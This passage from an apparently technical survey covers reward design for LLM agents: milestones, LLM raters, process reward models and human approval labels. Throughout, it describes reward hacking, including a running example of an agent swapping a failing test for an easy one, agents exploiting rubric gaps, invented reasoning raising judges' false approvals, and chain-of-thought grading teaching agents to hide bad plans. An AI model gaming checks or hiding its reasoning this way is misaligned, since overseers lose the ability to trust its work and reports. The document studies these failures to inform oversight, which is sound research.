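Web pages and desktop programs offer many routes to the same result, so a milestone has to describe a stage of the task rather than a sequence of clicks. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark where users revise their goal while a web agent is working, gives rules for writing such milestones. It uses them to time the next instruction rather than to set the agent's reward, but the rules apply to both uses. Any successful agent should reach the milestone, whatever pages it visits. Reaching the right search stage counts even if the search finds nothing, and the stage must be recognisable from the current page alone.

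Even good milestones aren't always necessary for success. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compared completed subgoals with final success and found that agents occasionally succeed by valid routes that skip some subgoals. The framework therefore treats subgoals as a graded signal of progress, not as requirements.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, rewards milestones in a fixed order. A small language model converts a description of the agent's action and the text of the next milestone into vectors. If their similarity exceeds a threshold, the agent receives that similarity as its reward and a pointer moves to the following milestone. The pointer prevents the agent from being rewarded twice for the same milestone, but it also leaves useful work unrewarded when it is done in a different order.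 For example, an agent that wrote a regression test before finding the faulty function would get nothing for the test at that point. If the agent supplies the description, it can also gain reward by imitating the milestone's wording. According to *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), the method roughly doubled success on hard tasks.

Checks on the state itself are harder to pass with persuasive text alone. *T1* (2026) describes training an agent for a command-line terminal with a reward that grows with the number of assertions (single true-or-false tests) the agent satisfies. A failed attempt that satisfies six of ten assertions gets a higher reward than one that satisfies two. This works only if each task has enough assertions, so designers spend less effort scoring attempts and more constructing tasks. T1's developers included enough assertions in the tasks they generated, and they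 note that another collection, TMax-15k, has too few. The reward covers the whole attempt, so a designer who wants step scores would have to rerun the assertions after each step and compare the result with the previous one.

### Dense, sparse and staged rewards

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how finely a designer should divide the reward. It uses TravelPlanner, where an agent searches for flights, hotels and other details and then writes an itinerary. A formatting model converts the itinerary into structured data, and rules check whether it makes common sense and meets the user's constraints, such as a budget.

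The dense reward counts the share of checks passed, adds bonuses for passing every check in a category, and adds another for full success. A coarser version keeps only the bonuses, and the sparse version pays only for full success. The staged version begins dense and becomes sparse as training proceeds, so "staged" refers to the training schedule and not to stages of the trip. All four score the whole attempt. Success rates on 1,000 test queries were as follows:

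| Reward | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Category bonuses and success | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from staged rewards while larger ones do well with the simpler dense reward. Their results support this only weakly. The staged reward leads by 1.1 and 1.7 points on the smaller models, but with 1,000 queries, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 2 points. The staged reward's 5.8-point deficit on the 7B model is more reliable. Rewarding only success came within 3.3 points of the best reward at every size.

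That may be because successes weren't very rare. The researchers trained the models on successful examples before reinforcement learning, and even the smallest model then solved 6.9% of the test queries. If all queries were equally hard, about 44% of that model's groups of eight attempts would contain a success, compared with 14% of groups in TRCA's early training. Hand-written partial credit should matter most where the fewest groups contain a success.

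The dense reward also made the 7B model worse at question-answering tasks outside travel planning. Its average fell from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7% after it, whereas the category bonuses raised it to 42.9%. The TravelPlanner scores couldn't have revealed this decline, because the reward used the same checks as the evaluation. Chen and colleagues list such overlap among the field's open problems, since training and evaluation can share mistaken assumptions about progress.

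### Criteria that code can't check

Some criteria can't be checked by a program. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a table through Resy when the agent books through OpenTable. A program can confirm the booking, but whether the substitute is acceptable depends on what the user wanted. The paper's solution is a written rubric that scores each subgoal, with a separate yes-or-no judgement of the outcome. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because of a login wall gets full marks for execution. Its predicted success at that point may be close to zero, so the rubric measures how well the agent worked, not how likely it is to finish.

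A language model can also judge a milestone by the user's instruction, not just by the milestone's wording. The prompts in *StructAgent* (2026), a system for computer-use agents, tell the model that the instruction takes priority over the milestone's label. The model must cite current evidence that every constraint holds, and it can request one read-only check when the screen doesn't show enough. It can therefore reject an action that satisfies the label but ignores the instruction, which a program that tests only for the label would accept. However, the model's verdict may change if it judges the same evidence again.

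## Using a language model as the rater

A designer can turn a general language model into a rater by writing a prompt, without training data or hand-coded milestones. The designer still has to decide what information to give the rater, what question to ask it and what scale to use.

### Choosing the question

Suppose the date-parsing agent replaces the failing test at step 4 with one that the broken function already passes. The rater sees the bug report, the earlier steps and the new test. A sensible answer depends on the question:

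| Question | Sensible answer |
|---|---|
| Is the new test valid and correct? | Yes |
| How likely is this agent to finish with all tests passing? | Very likely |
| Does this step help a careful programmer fix the bug? | No, it removes the evidence of the bug |
| Is this test better than one that reproduces the bug? | No |

Only the last two questions expose the trick. The comparison exposes it only because one of the candidates was a good test. A rater choosing between two easy tests would still pick one. Comparisons suit a program that has to select one of several proposed actions, but they don't produce a level that can be subtracted from the previous step's level.

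A yes-or-no scale is simple but hides small differences. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a judge labels each final answer yes, partial or no, and training counts "partial" as no. A scale from 0 to 10 preserves more detail, but it can't express the change from 0.40 to 0.45 when the agent reads the failing test. Describing what particular scores mean helps keep the ratings consistent. In a second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a rater checks whether an agent's summary of a loan application reveals the applicant's nationality. The prompt describes scores of 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10, from no reference to nationality (0) to nationality guiding the decision (10).

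The program multiplies that rating by −0.1 to get a penalty. If the rater's reply contains no valid score, the penalty is −0.3. Such replies were very rare, but a summary deserving a 10 would receive a smaller penalty, −0.3 instead of −1, if it caused the rater to produce one.

Designers can also ask for several ratings and average them. If each rating has a random error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two levels, each averaged over *n* independent ratings, has a standard deviation of

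$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With σ = 0.15, a single rating of each level gives an error of 0.21 in the change, which is larger than most of the changes in the date-parsing example. Reducing this error to 0.05 requires averaging 18 ratings per level, or about 1,800 calls for a trajectory of a hundred steps. Averaging doesn't remove any error that all the ratings share. Setting the model's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero makes repeated ratings agree, but they can still be wrong.

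Asking the model directly how much a step helped avoids subtracting one prediction of success from another. But the scores of steps that undo each other then no longer have to cancel, so an agent could again earn points by going in circles.

### A prompt that rates tests

In the coding experiment described earlier, where an agent writes tests and then code to pass them, Farquhar and colleagues used a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate the tests. The agent started from the same model. The rater received the problem and the tests, but no reasoning from the agent, which was instructed to output only the tests.

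The prompt specifies a fixed sequence of steps for rating each test. The rater identifies the input, works out step by step what the output should be, and then copies the test's expected output. It then decides whether the input is valid for the problem and whether the two outputs match. A test earns 1 point if both answers are yes, 0.3 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. The score is the average over all tests.

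A worked example in the prompt concerns a function that adds two numbers. A test expecting 5 + 2 to equal 7 earns 1, while a test expecting −1 + 2 to equal −1 earns 0.3, so the pair scores 0.65. Two suites of ten tests for the date parser would score as follows:

| Test suite | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight good tests, one with a valid input but a wrong expected output, one wrong on both counts | (8 + 0.3 + 0) / 10 | 0.83 |
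| Ten correct tests using almost the same date | 10 / 10 | 1.00 |

The second suite might miss the bug, but it gets a perfect score because the rubric doesn't include coverage, meaning how much of the required behaviour the tests exercise. A rater that follows every instruction correctly will therefore give the worse suite a higher score, even though the prompt describes the score as "the overall quality and effectiveness of the provided test suite". Farquhar and colleagues left coverage out on purpose, to represent an overseer who can check only part of the work, and agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the omission.

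Averaging also rewards deleting weak tests. Deleting the worst test from the first suite raises its score from 0.83 to 0.92. A separate reward for the number of tests removes this incentive. It falls from 1 to 0.9 when one test is missing, so the combined reward drops from 1.83 to 1.82.

The weights matter as much as the wording. The test-writing reward counts for a tenth of the code-writing reward, so improving the tests from 0.83 to 1.00 is worth 0.017, while passing one more of the ten tests is worth 0.1. Suppose the designer added a coverage question and the rater scored a set of ten easy tests at zero. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up both steps' rewards, the agent would lose 0.1 and could recover it by passing one more test.

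The answer to a question about coverage would also depend on what the rater thinks the program should do. A more objective check would be to run the tests on several deliberately broken date parsers and count how many fail.

### Judging steps but rewarding whole attempts

A rater finds errors more easily if it has the right answer to compare with. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that handles customer requests in a simulated shop. After each conversation, GPT-4.1 reads the whole exchange, including the agent's reasoning, along with the correct tool calls. It gives each turn a score of 1 for correct work, 0 for a minor problem or a consequence of an earlier major error, and −1 for the major error itself, such as cancelling the wrong order. Only one turn in a conversation can receive −1, so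 the rater has to locate the main mistake. Because it scores the turns in hindsight, this is not approval in the strict sense.

The training program adds 10 points for a successful conversation and up to 5 points for good turns, and it deducts 5 for a major error. Suppose the agent picks the wrong speaker at turn 4 of 10, after three good turns, and everything afterwards follows from that mistake. Each good turn is worth 0.5 points, so the conversation gets 3 × 0.5 − 5 = −3.5 points, compared with 15 for a flawless success.

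With GRPO, adding the judge raised success on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, from 51.3% to 53.9%. The retail set has 115 tasks, so this is a gain of three tasks, which could easily be chance. Mixing in mathematics problems during training raised success further, to 57.4%. Results from a separate voice-capable model, trained on the mathematics problems with and without the judge, give some support for the judge's benefit. Adding the judge raised that model's success from 31.3% to 36.5% with typed requests and from 34.8% to 37.4% with spoken ones.

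These gains came from adding the turn scores together and giving the whole conversation one reward. When Tan and colleagues gave each turn its own score as a reward, using a different algorithm, PPO, training became unstable and did worse than PPO without the judge. They suspect that this method relies too heavily on the judge scoring each turn correctly. Adding the scores together makes a mistake about one turn less harmful, but it loses the separate credit for each step, which was the reason for using the judge.

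*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also gives one score to the finished attempt during training, although its abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps. Its software agents work on issues from real code repositories. A language model, MiniMax 2.5, writes a rubric for each training issue that lists the files likely to matter, the kind of edit expected, good working habits and a reasonable number of steps. A smaller model learns to write similar rubrics.

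Each criterion has a weight. A rubric for the date bug might give 0.5 for editing the parser, 0.3 for a useful regression test and 0.2 for finishing within 20 steps. An attempt that fully meets the first and last criteria and half meets the second would score 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85.

Han and colleagues train a dedicated scorer on pairs of attempts. In some pairs only one attempt passed the tests, and in others a language model preferred one attempt's way of working under the rubric. If *s* is the resulting score between 0 and 1, the reward for an attempt is

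$$R=\gamma\,\mathbf{1}[\text{tests pass}]+(1-\gamma)\,s,\qquad \tfrac12<\gamma<1$$

With γ = 0.8, for example, failed attempts receive at most 0.2 and successful ones at least 0.8, so every success scores higher than every failure. But as with milestone points, a less reliable agent can score higher on average. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time with perfect rubric scores averages 0.76, while one that succeeds 80% of the time with an average rubric score of 0.5 averages 0.74.

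The weight also gives less protection against the rater's mistakes when every attempt in a group fails. This version of GRPO divides the reward differences within a group by their standard deviation, so if each reward is 0.2*s*, the factor 0.2 cancels and the rubric affects training at full strength. This helps when rubric scores reflect real progress, but it also gives the rater's mistakes their full effect.

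A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the rubric solved 38.9% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.2% when trained on test results alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 61.1% to 63.5%. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue with the rubric. With 500 issues, the difference between two independent success rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so either gain could be noise, though both are in the same direction.

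The scorer made a bigger difference when it rated single steps during use. The agent proposes several actions, the scorer rates the trajectory with each one added, and the program runs only the most promising:

| Method, 30-billion-parameter model | Issues solved | Minutes per issue |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 63.5% | 22.4 |
| Several full attempts in parallel | 69.9% | 63.8 |
| Scorer chooses each action | 71.2% | 36.5 |

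The smaller model gained only 1.8 points from the scorer's choices. The method's risk is a bad rubric. The rubric writer doesn't have the answer during use, so if it names the wrong file, the scorer may discard the action that would have led to the repair.

### Checking evidence before scoring

A rater can make many mistakes when judging a long transcript. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, narrow the job to small pieces of work that a program can check, which they call artifacts. An artifact might be a quotation from a source, an equation, or a version of some code with its test results. The verifier uses fixed rules instead of a language model to compare each artifact with the task's conditions and the recorded evidence.

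For a search task, the verifier checks whether a quoted passage appears in the page the agent retrieved. For code, it replays the agent's tests on the recorded version. The verifier assigns each result to the step that produced the artifact, and the weighted results for a trajectory sum to at most 1. The reasoning around an artifact doesn't affect whether it passes, however eloquent it is. A passed check shows only that the particular rule holds. A correct quotation, for example, can still be irrelevant to the question.

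Xu and colleagues compared the verifier with a language-model judge, Qwen3.5-9B, that scored the same kinds of intermediate work. Both trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with GRPO:

| Test | Outcome reward only | With language-model judge | With fixed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several sources) | 57.73% | 58.28% | 60.18% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.96% | 48.72% | 49.57% |
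| MATH-Vision (mathematics with images) | 33.22% | 35.20% | 34.54% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 33.33% | 36.67% | 40.00% |
| AIME 2026 | 52.50% | 53.33% | 55.83% |

The HotpotQA result is the most convincing because its validation set contains thousands of questions. AIME 2025 has only 30, so the verifier's lead over the judge on that benchmark could amount to a single problem. The judge did slightly better on MATH-Vision, where the fixed rules could confirm that the agent had cropped an image as recorded but not that the agent had understood it.

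The checks couldn't replace the final reward. On HotpotQA, rewarding only the retrieval of the correct supporting evidence produced 47.27% accuracy, barely above the untrained agent's 46.78%. Combining that reward with the outcome reward produced 61.40%.

A language-model judge can also use tools. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge that can run code before choosing between answers. Training gives the judge full reward only if its choice matches the reference label, its reply has the right format, and it uses the tool without errors or excessive calls. Such a judge could run the date agent's regression test on the original code instead of guessing from the text whether the test would fail. Unlike prompting a general model with a rubric, training a judge this way requires reliable labels.

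### Biases before any training

Language-model judges make systematic errors even when no agent has trained against them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) measured several of these errors using pairs of chatbot answers. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 kept the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude v1 in only 24%. Renaming the two assistants in the prompt raised Claude's consistency to 56%. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current raters, but designers can run the same test by swapping the order of candidates or rewording the prompt.

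The study also found that a wrong answer could mislead GPT-4 on a mathematics problem it could solve. It misgraded 14 of 20 answers with the basic prompt, 6 when it reasoned before scoring, and 3 when it first solved the problem separately and used its solution as a reference. The MONA prompt calls for similar reasoning, but the rater sees the test's expected output before working out its own.

Leniency is a particular problem when rating agents, because an agent may report success when it has failed. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù et al., 2025) compared 12 language-model judges with expert labels on web tasks. No judge exceeded 70% precision, so the experts labelled at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed as failures. When training compares steps with each other, leniency does harm mainly if the rater favours particular kinds of failure, such as those with a confident final message, since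 equal leniency towards every step has little effect on the comparison.

Judges can also prefer their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. This bias could affect several of the systems above. The MONA rater and agent began as the same model, and Xu and colleagues' judge comes from the same family as the agent. In SWE-TRACE, MiniMax 2.5 wrote many of the example attempts the agent learned from, as well as the rubrics and some of the preference judgements. A rater from another family would help show how much of a score comes from a shared style, though models from different companies may still share mistakes.

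### Showing the rater the agent's reasoning

A rater can see an agent's reasoning in an explanation that the agent writes for it or in the agent's chain of thought, the text it produces before acting. Either can contain information that the action lacks. For example, opening the wrong module looks less wasteful if the rater knows the agent did it to rule out a likely cause, and a plan to "make the test easier" would reveal the trick at step 4 before the agent edits the code.

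Some researchers reward the agent's reasoning itself. In *AWPO* (2025), a language model scores whether the reasoning is coherent, correct and suited to the agent's tool call. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Agentic Verifier for AI Agents*, by Tan, Peng and colleagues, argues that rewards computed from reasoning can significantly improve learning because they give more detailed guidance than the final answer does.

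The rater may score the agent's account of a step instead of the step itself. Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Judge*, tested this by rewriting the reasoning in 800 web-agent trajectories without changing the actions or the environment's responses. The rewriting raised judges' false approvals by as much as 90%, and invented signs of progress worked better than changes of style. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain an action before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. MONA does not prevent this, because the agent is rewarded immediately for a persuasive explanation.

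Grading an agent's chain of thought can also make it less useful for monitoring the agent. If a grader rewards acceptable-looking thoughts, training may teach the agent to hide a bad plan rather than abandon it. OpenAI includes chain-of-thought monitoring among its safeguards, and its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats models' limited control over their chains of thought as reassuring. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that it does not give its automated graders the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

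Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which graders had read chains of thought by mistake. OpenAI concluded that the mistake had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed. This evidence covers only accidental exposure in particular runs. A grader that deliberately rewards good-looking reasoning would put much stronger pressure on the chain of thought.

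Whether to show the rater the agent's reasoning depends partly on how the ratings are used. If the rater only chooses between actions while the agent is in use, it doesn't train the agent to write differently, so the main risk is that the chain of thought misleads the rater. During training, a designer can give the rater only the action and the recorded evidence, and send the chain of thought to a separate monitor whose findings don't affect the reward. The rater then loses some useful context, such as why the agent opened the wrong module. A short explanation could supply that context, if the rater checks each statement against the files and logs.

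## Training a scorer on human approval

A general language model scores steps by whatever standards it learned from its training data. A designer who wants scores that reflect the judgement of particular people, such as experienced programmers, can instead train a scorer on their ratings.

### From ratings to a scorer

The designer runs the agent, saves its trajectories and picks steps for people to rate. A random sample represents the agent's work fairly, but many of the steps will be routine, and a label on an obviously good step adds little information. Designers therefore often look for steps that the current scorer probably gets wrong.

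For the date bug, a rater needs the bug report, the earlier steps and the proposed action. If the label is meant to record approval in the strict sense, the rater must not see what happened next. A reference solution makes errors easier to find, but it can also bias raters against other valid solutions.

The simplest label is a yes (*y* = 1) or a no (*y* = 0). The model computes a raw number *f* for the step and squeezes it into a score *r* between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ. Zheng and colleagues give the usual loss, which training tries to make small:

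$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{binary}}=-y\log r-(1-y)\log(1-r)$$

Suppose a rater rejects a step in which the agent opens the wrong module. A score of 0.7 for that step gives a loss of 1.20, and a score of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.22. If seven out of ten raters approve a step, a score of 0.7 gives the lowest average loss. The score therefore predicts the share of raters who would approve the step, which may differ from the share of attempts that would succeed.

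Raters can also compare two candidate steps. If they prefer *u* to *v*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma\left(f(u)-f(v)\right)$$

With *f* = 1.5 for opening the right module and 0.5 for opening the wrong one, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%, for a loss of 0.31. Adding 10 to both values changes neither the probability nor the loss, so comparisons can't determine the zero point of *f*. If raters only compare actions proposed in the same state, the constant added to *f* can differ from state to state.

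Users of a finished product supply a third kind of label whenever they accept or reject a suggestion. With all three kinds, the agent starts to make mistakes that the old labels don't cover as it improves, so the designer samples new steps, collects labels for them and retrains the scorer.

### From 10,000 labels to 800,000

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had raters mark the first major mistake in a model's solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Raters also saw the problem and a reference solution. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or that would have to be undone to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions, all on problems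 where the model's most common answer was wrong.

The researchers then used scorers to choose among 96 solutions per problem. The chosen solution had a wrong final answer 14.1% of the time with the scorer trained on step labels and 14.8% with the one trained on final answers. Among chosen solutions with correct answers, 3.5% contained a faulty step with the step-label scorer and 4.4% with the final-answer scorer. Both differences could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the step-label scorer started from the weights of the final-answer scorer.

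Surprisingly, the outcome-trained scorer agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model, the harder MATH dataset and about 80 times as many labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has roughly 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. Raters marked a step "positive" if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and made progress, "neutral" if it met every criterion except progress, and "negative" otherwise. They knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution.

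The best results came from counting neutral steps as positive and multiplying the step probabilities together to score a solution. Because neutral steps counted as positive, the scores no longer distinguished correctness from progress. Multiplying the probabilities would work poorly for long agent trajectories, since a hundred steps at 0.99 each give a score of only 0.37.

Most of the labels came from ten rounds of active selection. In each round, the current scorer ranked new solutions, and raters received the highest-ranked ones with wrong answers, since the scorer had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. To measure the benefit, Lightman and colleagues replaced the raters with their large scorer and trained smaller scorers on its labels. With this setup, active selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. But retraining the model that selected the solutions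 was unstable and brought no improvement, so the argument for repeated retraining is based more on reasoning than on this experiment.

The final scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers had different training sets, but in the smaller simulation, where both kinds of scorer learned from the same solutions, training on step labels gave better results at every amount of data. According to Lightman and colleagues, a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, which would explain the earlier near-tie. They used the scorer only to choose among finished solutions and never trained a model to maximize its scores.

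Since then, researchers have mostly looked for cheaper labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a shift to automatic labels in mathematics. For agents, it describes a shift to estimates from eventual outcomes, because it is often unclear whether a single action is correct. In *PRO-CUA* (2026), a prompted model accepts or rejects each action a computer-use agent proposes.

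Marking the first error also transfers poorly to agents. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) keeps the practice for reasoning because the correctness of steps after an error can become ambiguous. But if a rater marked the date agent's opening of the wrong module as its first error, the four useful steps that follow would be labelled incorrect under Uesato and colleagues' rule and left unlabelled under Lightman and colleagues' rule.

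### Labels for agents

*GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by asking staff about each action separately. Its scorer rates agents that operate Android phones and learned from 52,000 human labels. Half the examples came from Android emulators and half from a dataset covering a wider range of apps. Staff marked whether each action helped or hindered completion of the whole instruction. GPT-4o wrote a rationale for each label, and the scorer learned to write its own rationale before giving a verdict. The team chose human labels because GPT-4o's were less accurate.

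Raters could also press an "unsure" button, and the team discarded those examples. The scorer was therefore not trained on the steps people found hardest to judge, though it still has to score them. The team also kept equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so the score doesn't match the actual probability of approval. If 80% of an agent's real steps are good, a step scored 0.5 would have about an 80% chance of approval.

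The scorer receives only the instruction, the current screen and the proposed action. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) groups it with methods that judge actions in a fixed local context, and argues that an action's role depends on the wider trajectory. For example, a tap on "back" may correct a mistake or undo useful work, and the current screen alone may not show which.

On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 32.8% to 40.5% after training on these scores and to 37.0% after training on outcomes. These rates correspond to about 38, 47 and 43 tasks, so the four-task advantage over outcome rewards could be chance. Without further training, the agent reached 37.9% when the scorer chose among three proposed actions. For web agents, Web-Shepherd instead uses comparisons, with a collection of about 40,000 preference pairs for single steps.

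The clearest account of accept-or-reject training comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests edits as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts one by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

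$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion whenever *p* is below 25%. The users' decisions supply the reward directly, so there is no separate scorer. The method needs decisions about the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version and gathers data on it in 1.5 to 2 hours. GitHub Copilot apparently used a separate scorer in 2022. A small model with 11 inputs filtered its suggestions, and Jackson and colleagues guess that this model predicted acceptance.

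The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes and usage stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

A user's silence is harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source version of this training that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user edits something else or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A suggestion that a programmer spends 11 seconds checking therefore counts as rejected, so the rule rewards suggestions that people can accept quickly.

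In March 2026 Cursor described a five-hour training cycle for Composer, its coding agent. In a test against the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Both measures reflect what happened after the edit, so they cover more than approval in the strict sense.

### What approval measures

Before anyone trains an agent on approval, they need to know how much of the future it already includes. That depends partly on the question:

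| Study | What the label says about a step |
|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | No major mistake so far |
| Lightman and colleagues | Correct and reasonable, with or without progress |
| Chen and colleagues | Helps or hinders the whole instruction |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that correctness labels don't necessarily indicate whether a model is on the right path. Chen and colleagues' labels do take later steps into account, because a rater has to imagine the rest of the task to judge whether a tap helps with the whole.

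People may consider an action's later consequences when they judge it, even without being asked to. Knox and Stone built TAMER on this assumption. For example, someone watching a program play Tetris disapproves of a badly placed piece at once, long before the stack reaches the top. TAMER therefore ranks actions by the approval it predicts for each one, without adding approval that may come later.

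In 2017 James MacGlashan and colleagues found that feedback also depends on the learner's recent performance, with people judging the same behaviour more favourably after improvement than after decline. An advantage is relative in a similar way, because it compares an action with the policy's usual behaviour. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore uses human feedback in place of the advantage when it updates the policy.

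Many methods that learn rewards from human preferences assume that people compare two pieces of behaviour by the reward each one collects. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox et al., 2024) examines what happens if people instead compare how far each piece departs from the best possible behaviour. The fitted model then approximates the advantage under the best policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. If the advantage values are exact, an agent that maximises their sum still acts optimally, so mistaking them for rewards can be harmless.

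The trouble starts when the scores are off by a constant *c*. Over *T* steps the agent then collects

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(A_t+c\right)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t+cT$$

In the date-bug example, progress sums to 0.60 for a successful attempt and −0.40 for a failure. If every score is 0.1 too high, a 6-step success totals 1.2 and a 20-step failure totals 1.6, so an agent trained on this sum would learn to keep going instead of finishing. If every score is too low, it learns to stop early.

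Such offsets arise easily because the pairwise loss leaves *c* undetermined. Scores between 0 and 1 are also never negative, so an extra step can only add to the total. In later experiments, Knox and Stone found that human trainers give more praise than criticism, and that a program that sums this feedback with little discounting can go in circles to collect more of it.

Chen and colleagues' training could reward an agent for taking unnecessary steps. Their reward combines the step score with a format score, and their algorithm adds up later rewards with a discount. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, ten harmless taps can earn more than two taps that finish the task. The agent still improved, so this incentive didn't dominate in that run.

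Knox and colleagues recommend using a learned advantage directly, by taking the action with the highest advantage. Uesato and colleagues did something similar in one experiment. They treated each step as a separate episode, generated 96 candidates, kept the one with the highest score and trained the model to imitate the results. Final-answer error was 12.9%, almost the same as the 12.7% they got by selecting whole solutions with an outcome-trained scorer. MONA also trains each step only on the approval that step receives. Adding a constant to every approval score then does no harm, but the approval has to account for all the later consequences the agent needs to consider.

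### What raters can't judge

Human labels are slow to collect. Assuming one minute per label, 52,000 labels would take about 870 hours, and that is only enough to label every turn of about 800 coding attempts of 64 turns each. Skilled raters are also scarce. Uesato and colleagues accepted 21 of 91 candidates after a test, then dropped four for disagreeing too often with the others and discarded their labels, which made up 21% of the training labels.

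Even the remaining raters agreed much less on some solutions than on others. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Raters looking for the first error in the training solutions reached 0.915, which is slightly inflated because the researchers had filtered raters on the same data. When the final answer was correct and raters had to decide whether all the reasoning was sound, kappa fell to 0.34. They still agreed on 87% of these solutions, but approval was so common that chance would have produced about 80% agreement. Raters judging the date agent would probably show the same pattern. They would easily find the mistake in a failed attempt but disagree about a doubtful edit that passed every test.

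Agreement between labels also depends on the type of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a scorer for models that search documents before answering, using labels from a language model. The research team's own labels for 50 trajectories matched these labels 84% of the time. When a more capable model checked the labels separately, agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage added anything new and useful.

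Random disagreement among raters mostly pulls scores towards the middle, and more labels can compensate for it. Shared mistakes are worse, because the scorer learns them as if they were correct. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. Training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming tasks. The experiment tested complete answers from older models, but a rater who judges agent steps under time pressure has the same difficulty.

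*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews newer evidence from people who work with agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its unit tests. A developer who makes these assumptions would approve the date agent's easy replacement test.

### Tired overseers

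Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. An agent produces more material than anyone can read and keeps asking for permission, so users start approving without looking closely. Over time they also get out of practice at catching errors. If developers treat the resulting approvals as evidence of good work, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, whether or not anyone intends it. Users are then likely to check even less closely.

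Fatigue alone needn't mislead a scorer. If tired overseers approved everything, good steps would still score higher than bad ones, only by less. The greater danger is that tired people respond to different features of a step. Suppose they approve at these invented rates:

| Overseer | Flawed step with a fluent summary | Good step with a plain summary |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20% | 90% |
| Tired | 95% | 60% |

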